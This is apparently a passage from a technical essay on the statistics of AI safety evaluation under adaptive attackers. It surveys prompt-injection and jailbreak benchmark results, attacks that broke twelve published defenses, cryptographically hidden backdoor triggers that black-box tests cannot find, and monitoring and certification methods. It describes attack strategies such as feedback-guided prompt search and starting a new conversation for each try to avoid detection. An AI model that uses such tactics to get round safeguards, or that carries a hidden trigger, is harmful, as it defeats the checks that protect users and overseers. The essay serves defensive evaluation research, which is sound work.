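A model could always fail when the prompt contains one particular 40-bit string and never fail otherwise. If each test prompt contains one random 40-bit string, p is about 9 × 10^(−13), because there are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) such strings. The developer's 3,000 draws have about a 1 in 370 million chance of exposing the flaw, and even a billion draws would miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

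Someone who knows the string makes the model fail on the first try. Everyone else has to search for it, and the length of the search depends on what the model's responses reveal:

| What the attacker learns from each try | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the model failed | about 1.1 trillion |
| Also whether the first 20 bits are all correct | about 2.1 million |
| How many of the 40 bits are correct | 41 |

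The search with 41 tries works as follows.

1. The attacker sends 40 zeros and learns how many bits are correct.
2. The attacker changes the first bit to a one. If the count rises, the attacker keeps the change, and if it falls, the attacker undoes it.
3. The attacker does the same for every bit up to the 39th, which brings the total to 40 tries.
4. The count now also reveals whether the last bit is correct. If it is wrong, the attacker changes it and sends the finished string as the 41st try.

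Without the counts, 41 different guesses would succeed about once in 27 billion searches. Feedback from the counts raises the conditional failure rate, the probability that the next draw fails given everything that has happened so far, from below one in a trillion to 100% by the 41st try. The earlier formulas for repeated attempts don't account for this increase because they assume that an attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

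### Separating feedback from repetition

A real model's partial answer or explained refusal can also tell an attacker what to change. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much such feedback helps. They built 21 scenarios in which a model performs a task, such as scoring vendors or sorting support tickets, while an attacker controls part of the text it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier responses, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

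In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the battles against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. This increase alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, since an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts.

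Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles, while those who also had 15 attempts but no such record won none of 36. The samples are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In another control, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender also had a memory of earlier rounds. Testers start each draw in a new conversation to keep the draws independent. An attacker can do the same to keep the model from detecting a series of related attempts.

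Attacks also worked much better against the model they were developed on. When Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful battles, the prompts succeeded again in 67% of trials against the original defender but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. Testing a model with attacks developed against another can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who knew them

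A static test set is a list of prompts fixed before anyone built or saw the defense under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of defenses relied too heavily on static test sets, or on general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. They took 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. For most of these defenses, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

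In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results, and uses the most promising prompts to write the next batch. One version adjusts the prompt using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Another trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success. A search version uses a language model to vary the best prompts found so far. More than 500 people also attacked the defenses by hand in an online competition.

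| Defense | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
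| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack raised those rates above 95% on the same benchmark. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The static results were accurate for the listed attacks but did not predict how well new ones would work.

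The search broke MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked, because some prompts happened to trigger a harmful action only in the first run. Once the attacker knew about the second run, the search quickly found prompts that produced different behavior in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't explain the results. Unlike many real attackers, theirs had plenty of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores, which help an attacker in much the same way as the count of correct bits. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defenses, so the table is not a ranking. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

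### Adaptive tests in 2026

Newer defenses have the same problem. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker controlled a pop-up on the page and tried to make the agent enter login details, grant a permission or download a file before the defense raised an alarm. The attacker knew how the defense worked but had no access to its weights. A language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback such as the defense's explanations.

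The benchmark has 360 attack pages. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time across 10 defense setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time across 11 setups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Ten rounds is far fewer than the thousands of attempts in the earlier repeated-sampling experiments, but an explanation of why an attack failed is much more useful than a bare refusal.

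Some developers now report how success grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions, favoring those that worked on several models. The chance that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. For the strongest model from another developer, the chance with 15 attempts is 9.2%.

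Even this static benchmark has to change as attackers learn. Schneier on Security's July post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The September figures for the same model were 0.4% and 4.8%. Between the two dates, Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report. It also changed which safeguards were active during the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

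Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can create a false sense of security. It also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. In the coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking. The last column shows the results when the models were also protected by probes, which inspect incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

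| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 far more often. The probes cut the success rate for Opus 5 to a fifth. They helped much less against repeated attempts, since the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 35 to 40 of the 40 scenarios, depending on the model.

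The figures for Fable 5.1 are for a product that also includes a safety classifier and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the classifier flags. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through it, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A developer who tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed the part of the system most vulnerable to attack.

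Anthropic considers the stronger test useful as a stress test but not as a forecast of real attacks. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt. Those are good reasons to expect lower success rates in practice, but they depend on assumptions about attackers that the test didn't check.

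Defenses can also improve. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers trying to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. In September, Shade succeeded in two of 14 scenarios of this kind against Fable 5.1, also with 200 attempts each and no probes. The attacks may have differed, so the figures don't measure progress exactly. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

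### What a black-box test cannot rule out

These experiments found flaws by searching for them. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong a tester can be if the search finds nothing. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of trigger prompts. A share s of test prompts are triggers, and so are at least a share d of deployment prompts. L is the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates on trigger prompts and on other prompts. If the tester takes n independent draws and estimates the failure rate in deployment, then for at least one of the two models the average error is at least

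(d · L / 4) · (1 − s)^n

The argument has three steps.

1. With probability (1 − s)^n, the test contains no triggers. Both models then produce the same results, so the tester has no way to tell them apart.
2. The tester has to give the same estimate for both, although their true failure rates differ by at least d · L. The two errors must add up to at least d · L, so their average is at least half of that.
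3. Multiplying by the probability in step 1 gives (d · L / 2) · (1 − s)^n. Srivastava's proof uses a less exact step and arrives at a quarter instead of a half, which is still a valid lower bound.

If a trigger always causes a failure and occurs in one test prompt in 100,000 but one deployment prompt in ten, the formula gives an average error of at least 2.4 percentage points with 3,000 draws. The developer's clean test would put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the trigger occurred in one test prompt in 1,000, this minimum would fall to 0.12 points, because a test of 3,000 prompts would probably include the trigger.

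Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each prompt in the light of earlier outputs. The paper constructs a set of triggers so evenly scattered that every new prompt has the same chance s of being one, whatever the tester has already seen. Outputs to other prompts contain no hints. This is the 40-bit problem without the count of correct bits, and adapting doesn't help. The minimum average error is

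(s · L / 4) · (1 − n · s)

With the same rare trigger and 3,000 prompts, this is about 0.0002 percentage points. The number is small because triggers scattered this evenly are, on average, as rare in deployment as in the test. They can be rare in the test but common in deployment only if someone knows where they are. In Srivastava's cryptographic example, anyone with a secret key can turn every deployment prompt into a trigger. Without the key, a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding a trigger, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold and the tester has no other way to compute the model's hidden check.

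Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases and don't show that ordinary models contain such triggers. A trigger with no hints is as hard for an outside attacker to find as it is for the tester, so the main danger is from someone who already knows it, such as a person who planted it during training. Ordinary jailbreaks seem easier to find, since the attackers in the experiments above made rapid progress from feedback. Developers can run the same searches before release and give their own testers better feedback than outsiders will get.

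### Are attackers just another distribution?

A defender of sampled guarantees could reply that attackers are just another source of prompts, so if ordinary traffic leaves them out, the developer should sample prompts from attackers too and compute a new bound.

This is correct for any fixed strategy, as the scripted conversations in C3LLM showed. It holds even for an attacker who learns over many conversations, if the tester counts the whole campaign as one draw. A developer who tried the bit-counting strategy on the imaginary model would find the flaw in the first campaign.

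The developer can also test several strategies together. Suppose each test campaign uses one of ten strategies, chosen uniformly at random, and 3,000 campaigns produce no failures. The average success rate is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Each strategy's success rate has a weight of one tenth in that average, so at the same confidence level, no strategy succeeds in more than 1% of the campaigns that use it. This guarantee covers a varied group of attackers, and it may be enough if most attackers copy methods that are already public.

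The 95% confidence level applies only to an attack strategy that the tester fixed before the test. A later attacker can study the defense, try several strategies and keep whichever works, and the guarantee doesn't cover a strategy chosen this way. This resembles testing 1,000 filters and picking the one with the best results, except that the attacker makes the choice.

The union bound solved the problem for filters but is little help here. The developer could check all 1,000 filters on the same 3,000 outputs, but a new attack strategy sends new prompts, so the developer has to sample new outputs to test it. For the imaginary model, "always send this string" is a different strategy for each of 1.1 trillion strings. Testing one string reveals nothing about the others, so the developer would have to try nearly all of them.

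Sampling real attacks after release and updating the bound is worthwhile, but the new bound reflects only the attackers who were active when the developer collected the sample. If the developer then blocks their methods, those attackers have a reason to switch methods, so the distribution of attacks depends on the defense. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows more generally that a bound established during an assessment need not hold afterwards for an attacker who keeps access to the system.

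### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

As the scripted attacks showed, the success rate of one strategy sets a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, but no upper limit. If p(π) is the success rate of strategy π, and p* is the highest success rate of any strategy available to the attacker, then

p* ≥ p(π)

More draws make the estimate of p(π) more precise but don't reveal how much better another strategy would do.

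In the tests of Opus 5, for example, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its 8,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on its success rate in these scenarios was about 3.0%. Even if that limit is correct, it applies only to the earlier attacker. The stronger one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

Automated attackers can also succeed less often than people do. On a selection of scenarios and defenses, Nasr and colleagues found that their search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in the human competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

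A demonstrated success rate applies only to the system that the testers attacked and to attackers with the same access. An attack that relied on seeing a filter's confidence score may not work for someone who can't see the score. If the developer fixes the flaw, the old success rate no longer describes the current system.

A low success rate against strong attackers still shows that particular methods failed despite a known amount of effort, so a successful attack may take more skill, time or money. But an upper limit on p* has to cover every strategy the attacker could use, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers define security this way, over all attackers with limited computing power. For a language model, restricting what the surrounding system can do sometimes provides such a limit. If an agent cannot send email, for example, no prompt can make it leak a file by email,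 however many times the attacker tries.

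## Guarantees that need less than i.i.d. sampling

Suppose the developer hires a red team to attack the model, and its members read every output before writing the next prompt. They make 2,995 attempts and none succeeds. The attempts are neither independent nor identically distributed, so the clean-test formula doesn't apply. The developer can still draw some conclusions from them, because several statistical methods need weaker assumptions.

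### Betting against a failure rate

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and wants to discredit the claim that the model's conditional failure rate is always at least 0.1%. This rate is the chance that the model fails on the next attempt, given everything so far. Before each attempt, the gambler bets all their money that the model will pass, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.1%.

1. If the model passes, the gambler's wealth is divided by 0.999, a gain of about 0.1%.
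2. If the model fails, the gambler loses everything.

If the claim is true, the model passes with probability at most 0.999. The gambler's expected wealth after a bet is then at most 0.999 × (1/0.999) = 1 times what it was before. This holds however the red team chose the prompt, because the calculation uses only the conditional failure rate. The gambler's wealth is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its current value.

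By Ville's inequality (1939), a supermartingale that starts at 1 and can't go below zero has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why, suppose a gambler in this position starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20. The expected final wealth is still at most $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the expected wealth above $1.

After 2,995 attempts without a failure, the gambler has just over $20. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the conditional failure rate was below 0.1% on at least one attempt. A similar argument, with odds that follow the true conditional rate on each attempt, shows with the same confidence that the average of these rates over the 2,995 attempts was below 0.1%. Independent draws would require the same number of attempts.

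This guarantee does not cover later attempts. If the red team uses its notes from 2,995 failed attempts to find a prompt that always works, as feedback made possible in the search for the 40-bit string, attempt 2,996 is certain to succeed. The average conditional success rate over all 2,996 attempts could still be as low as 0.03%.

A gambler who stakes everything can't recover from a single failure. One who stakes half gains about 0.05% on every pass and loses half on a failure. This gambler needs 5,987 clean attempts to reach $20, or about 7,400 attempts with one failure. The developer can check the wealth after every attempt and stop as soon as it reaches $20, without raising the 5% error. A fixed-size test with one failure needs only about 4,740 draws, so being able to stop at any time requires a larger sample.

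Running one such game for every possible failure rate gives a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once, however long sampling continues. At any moment, the interval contains the rates whose gamblers have never reached $20. If the conditional rate changes, the natural quantity to estimate is its average so far. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives limits for this average without assuming anything about how the rate changes. The limits in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) are also for a running average, but they are approximations that rely on large samples.

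### Monitoring after release

The gambler can also bet that a deployed system fails too often. Suppose b is the highest acceptable failure rate and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must fix before each draw. A failure multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(1 − b), and a pass multiplies it by 1 − λb. With b = 0.1% and λ = 9, a failure multiplies the wealth by about ten and a pass reduces it by 0.9%. Two failures in the first 175 draws are enough to reach $20 and raise an alarm. If the conditional failure rate never exceeds 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

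Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed models need methods of this kind because exchangeability is hard to justify when users adapt to earlier answers, search tools return changing documents, and companies update their models. Xie proposes treating whole interactions as a dependent process and monitoring a score computed from them.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the betting test to judges. When a judge's scores for a product drop, either the product has become worse or the provider has changed the judge without notice. To detect a change in the judge, Li keeps 200 old answers with human ratings and has the current judge rescore one at every fifth item. The gambler bets that the typical gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings will shift. Only a change in the judge can cause such a shift, because the answers and their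 human ratings never change.

Li compared this with a rolling z-test, a common industry practice that checks after every new observation whether the recent average differs significantly from the baseline. On streams where nothing had changed, the z-test raised false alarms 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% of the time for summaries. The z-test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check, so the overall chance grows over a long stream. The betting test raised false alarms on 3% of the streams, below its permitted 10%.

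Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The betting test detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. With only 50 human-rated answers, one of which was rescored at every 20th item, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm but not of a missed change, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that the test had too little data.

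The guarantee also requires a known baseline. In Leong's study of safety classifiers, the betting test used a baseline average estimated from 500 scores, so Ville's inequality doesn't strictly apply. Leong's main detector, which compares a sliding window of recent scores with a reference window, has no guarantee over unlimited time either. Leong set its alarm threshold using simulations, and its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed production traffic unless it was recalibrated on representative traffic.

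### Certificates that survive model updates

A developer who issues a new 95% certificate after each of 100 model updates may well publish a false one. If the certificates are independent and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) keeps the total error within a fixed budget. Its system answers questions from retrieved documents and returns a set of possible answers, which counts as a miss if it leaves out the correct one.

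1. The operator chooses the next configuration and only then collects fresh questions with known answers.
2. These questions determine the threshold for the sets and an allowance, which is an upper limit on the miss rate. With 100 questions and a target of 10%, for example, the allowance is 17.5%, with a 1.25% chance that the true miss rate is higher.
3. After release, a gambler bets on every question that misses exceed the allowance. The gambler's wealth carries over from one configuration to the next.

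Every calibration attempt uses up part of a total error budget δ_cal, even if the operator discards the result. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ_e. Over the whole life of the service, the chance of a false alarm is then at most

δ_e + δ_cal

The number of updates can be unlimited, and each can depend on everything seen so far.

Dubey and Huo tested this on simulated streams of multiple-choice questions with a small Qwen model and a total budget of 5%. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. When they replaced the model with a weaker one and calibrated it on fresh questions, its miss rate was 8.9%, below the target of 10%. The miss rate was 15.4% when they calibrated it on the old model's scores.

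Each certificate still assumes that the questions it covers resemble its calibration questions. An attacker can violate this assumption, and the gambler may then detect the extra misses. But every bet requires the correct answer to the question. A safety team would similarly need a reliable verdict on each output, and the alarm would go off only after the harm had happened.

### Adjusting the threshold after every error

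Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability altogether. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). As in ordinary conformal prediction, the system returns a set of answers and aims for a chosen miss rate, but it corrects itself after every question. Write α for the target miss rate, a_t for the working rate that sets the current threshold, and γ for the step size. After question t,

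a_(t+1) = a_t + γ · (α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each correct set raises the working rate by 0.1 percentage points, which makes later sets smaller. Each miss lowers it by 0.9 points, which makes them larger.

The working rate can't run away. Below zero, the set contains every possible answer and never misses, so the rate rises again. Above 100%, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. It therefore stays between −1% and 101%. The total of all corrections is γ times the difference between the permitted and the actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. If the working rate starts at 10%, the number of misses among the first T questions is at most

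0.1 · T + 11

After 1,000 questions, there have been at most 111 misses. This bound involves no probability and holds for any sequence of questions, including one that an attacker writes.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one. An attacker can choose which questions the system misses. Suppose one question in ten is about drug doses, and an attacker can make the system miss all of these and none of the others. The miss rate is 10%, so the system meets a 10% target even though it gives a wrong set for every dose question.

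An attacker can also use easy questions to set up a long run of errors. If the system answers 500 very easy questions without a miss, the working rate rises from 10% to 60%. The attacker then switches to hard questions, and in the worst case the system misses 67 in a row before its sets include every answer. The overall miss rate across all 567 questions is only 11.8%.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) studies coverage over short periods. Their earlier short-term result assumed a particular kind of random process, a known amount of drift and a fixed model. The newer method needs none of these, but they still assume that coverage changes smoothly with the working rate in order to turns its bound into a statement about local coverage. An attacker who chooses each question after seeing the previous prediction set may violate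 that assumption.

The method also needs the correct answer after every question. It keeps adjusting its threshold during a harmful change, so its miss rate can look normal throughout. Dubey and Huo point out that its output therefore doesn't reveal the change.

### Attackers who can't aim precisely

The density ratio cap κ described earlier also works against attackers who adapt. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) study an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far and chooses a new probability distribution at every step, from which the next input is drawn at random. The only restriction is that no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, so 1/σ plays the role of κ. Smoothed analysis comes from the study of algorithms that are fast on almost all inputs but very slow on a few. A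 little random noise makes those few inputs almost impossible to hit.

If the same cap held relative to the developer's P, the conditional failure rate at every step would be at most κp, whatever the attacker had learned from feedback. The attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a stronger result by showing that the adversary's inputs can be picked from a larger i.i.d. sample. At each step, they take k independent uniform draws and accept or reject each at random, with acceptance more likely for inputs the adversary favors. The first accepted draw has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. With a cap of 100 and k = 1,500, the chance that all 1,500 draws are rejected is about 3 in 10 million. Over 3,000 steps, the probability that all the adversary's inputs are among the 4.5 million i.i.d. draws is therefore above 99.9%. If that many i.i.d.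 draws are unlikely to include anything from some small set of inputs, the adversary's inputs are also unlikely to include anything from it.

This changes what a filter can learn while under attack. Some filters flag every input with a score above a cutoff. How hard such a class of rules is to learn from i.i.d. examples depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can either flag or pass any single input, but no cutoff can flag the lower-scoring of two inputs without also flagging the other.

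The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an unrestricted adversary can force on any deterministic learner, even though some rule in the class fits every answer. It is infinite for cutoffs. The adversary presents a score in the middle of the range where the cutoff could still be, then declares the learner's guess wrong. Half the range remains, so the adversary can repeat this forever.

Under a density ratio cap, the adversary can't keep aiming at a shrinking range. After 20 halvings, the range is about a millionth of its original width, and with a cap of 100, the next input has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling inside it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that learnability then depends on the VC dimension d, as it does under i.i.d. sampling. If the cap is 1/σ, then over T steps the learner makes at most about √(T · d · ln(1/σ)) more mistakes than the best fixed rule in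 the class, ignoring smaller terms. Because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the cap, even a loose cap helps. The bound doesn't limit how many mistakes the best fixed rule makes, so that rule may still be a poor filter.

The guarantee still assumes the cap, and an attacker who types an exact prompt breaks it. Always sending one particular 40-bit string requires a κ of 1.1 trillion. The cap is more plausible if something outside the attacker's control adds randomness to the prompt before the model reads it.

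### Auditing a random sample of live traffic

Another option is to let attackers send whatever they like and have reviewers examine a random sample of the conversations. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, ask whether such a sample stays representative if the attacker can see which items have been kept. In their game, the attacker submits items one at a time, a sampler randomly decides whether to keep each one, and the attacker sees the decision before choosing the next item.

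If the items are numbers between 0 and 1, a simple attack ruins the sample.

1. The attacker submits 0.5.
2. If the sampler keeps it, the attacker continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.
3. The attacker submits the midpoint of the remaining range and repeats step 2.

Each new number is larger than every number the sampler has kept and smaller than every number it has discarded. At the end, the sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is far below the stream's median. This happens even though the sampler's coin tosses are fair, because the later numbers depend on the earlier tosses.

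Woodruff and Zhou (2026) emphasize in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that this dependence can arise without malice. For example, a recommendation system's output affects what its users click on, and those clicks become its next input. In a safety audit, reviewers who ban abusive accounts reveal which conversations they have sampled, and the remaining users can adjust.

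A larger sample solves the problem if the auditor has a limited list of questions. Suppose the auditor wants to know the share of traffic in each of |R| categories, all to within ε. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that, whatever the attacker does, it is enough to maintain a random sample of size

2 · [ln|R| + ln(2/δ)] / ε²

For 1,000 categories, an error of at most five percentage points and 95% confidence, a sample of about 8,500 conversations is enough. If the attacker couldn't react, the VC dimension of the categories would replace ln|R| in the formula, apart from constants. There is also a proof that in some cases an adaptive attacker forces the sample size to be nearly this large.

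Their halving attack needs numbers with about as many binary digits as there are items in the stream, which they consider unrealistic. Prompts can hold numbers that long, since about 180 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can encode 3,000 binary digits. But the attack would mainly distort the sample's alphabetical order, which doesn't matter to a safety auditor. A fixed list of harm categories gives the attacker much less to exploit.

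Precision is a bigger obstacle, because the formula has ε² in the denominator. Estimating a single category to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 7.4 million conversations. The auditor can avoid this by drawing the sample at the end of the day, when the day's log is fixed. The clean-test formula then gives a valid limit for that log, even if every conversation in it came from an adaptive attacker.

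### Defenses that make their own random draws

A defender can also add randomness after the attacker has committed to a prompt. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *SmoothLLM*, a defense against attacks such as GCG that add an optimized suffix to a harmful request. They found that small random changes to the suffix usually make such an attack fail.

1. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each.
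2. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels the answers.
3. If more than half the answers are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of these. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

For any given prompt, the N copies are i.i.d. by construction, because the defender makes the random changes. The attacker can influence how likely each copy is to produce a harmful answer but can't make the draws depend on each other. If each copy gives a harmless answer with probability c, the defense succeeds with probability

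Σ C(N, t) · c^t · (1 − c)^(N−t), for t from N/2 to N

with N/2 rounded up if N is odd. With ten copies and a c of 80%, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. With a c of 20%, it succeeds only 3.3% of the time, so voting makes a strong attack stronger.

Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. This lets them calculate c by counting. For example, if a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters at random, then about 98% of copies are harmless when k is 6. They describe the assumption as a simplification, but their experiments support it for the suffixes they tested.

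SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG from 98% for one model and 51% for another to below 1% for both. A version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the original. But against PAIR, which uses a language model to write persuasive prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate for two of the models tested. It also made the models less useful. In one setting, Llama 2's accuracy on a reasoning benchmark fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

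### Why a fitted assumption is not enough

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success doesn't drop to zero after a certain number of changes. It falls gradually and levels off above zero. For random character changes to GCG suffixes against Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. For an ε of 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In the 240-character example, c is then at least 0.95 × 98%, or about 93%, and a majority vote among ten copies still almost always succeeds. An ε of 1% is out of reach for any k, because the curve never falls below 1.3%.

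The new assumption is more realistic, but it concerns a single suffix, and its numbers come from a curve that averages over a sample of attacks. A 5% average could mean that every suffix survives in 5% of the altered copies, in which case the vote would stop almost all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives every change and the rest survive none, and voting doesn't help against that one. The two imaginary models that both fail 0.1% of the time have the same ambiguity. An attacker who tries many suffixes and keeps the most robust will end up with the kind that survives every change.

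The defender's draws are still independent, but the guarantee also depends on future attacks resembling the ones in the sample. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who can't adapt the suffix to the altered copies, and they acknowledge that their curves may not hold for other attacks or models.

Attacks of a different kind are already common. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM with 100 jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios. The prompts came from public sources and their own work, and weren't adapted to the defense. Changing a few characters doesn't change the meaning of such a prompt, so there is no fragile suffix to disrupt. Averaged over six open models, the attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without SmoothLLM and 15.17% of the time with it. For one model, Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38%.

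### Limiting the number of edits

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, assume instead that the attacker can change only a limited number of tokens. Their defense shows the model multiple copies of the user's prompt, each with most of its tokens hidden at random, and decides whether to refuse by majority vote. They also train the model to recognize harmful requests from these partial prompts.

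Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each copy shows ten, and the attacker changes five. About 58% of the copies then show none of the changed tokens, so the model responds to them exactly as it would have without the changes. In the worst case, the model complies with all the other copies. If it refused more than 92% of the copies of the original request, it still refuses more than half the copies of the edited one, whichever five tokens the attacker changed and however the attacker chose them. With seven changes, fewer than half the copies are unaffected, and no guarantee of this kind is possible.

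The defender can establish the 92% with a Clopper-Pearson limit, since the random selections are independent. At the 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues use, this takes 79 copies, all refused. The condition printed in their paper is looser than the one in this example. A refusal rate of 95% would satisfy it even if nine in ten copies showed a changed token, and the attacker could then reverse the majority. The number of edits they certify can therefore be too high.

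In the paper's experiments on Llama 3, the defense reduced the success rate of optimized attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is evidence about the attacks tested, whereas a correct certificate would cover every attack within the permitted number of edits. But the limit on edits is an assumption about the attacker, and someone who writes a role-play jailbreak from scratch doesn't need to stay within a few tokens of a request the model refuses.
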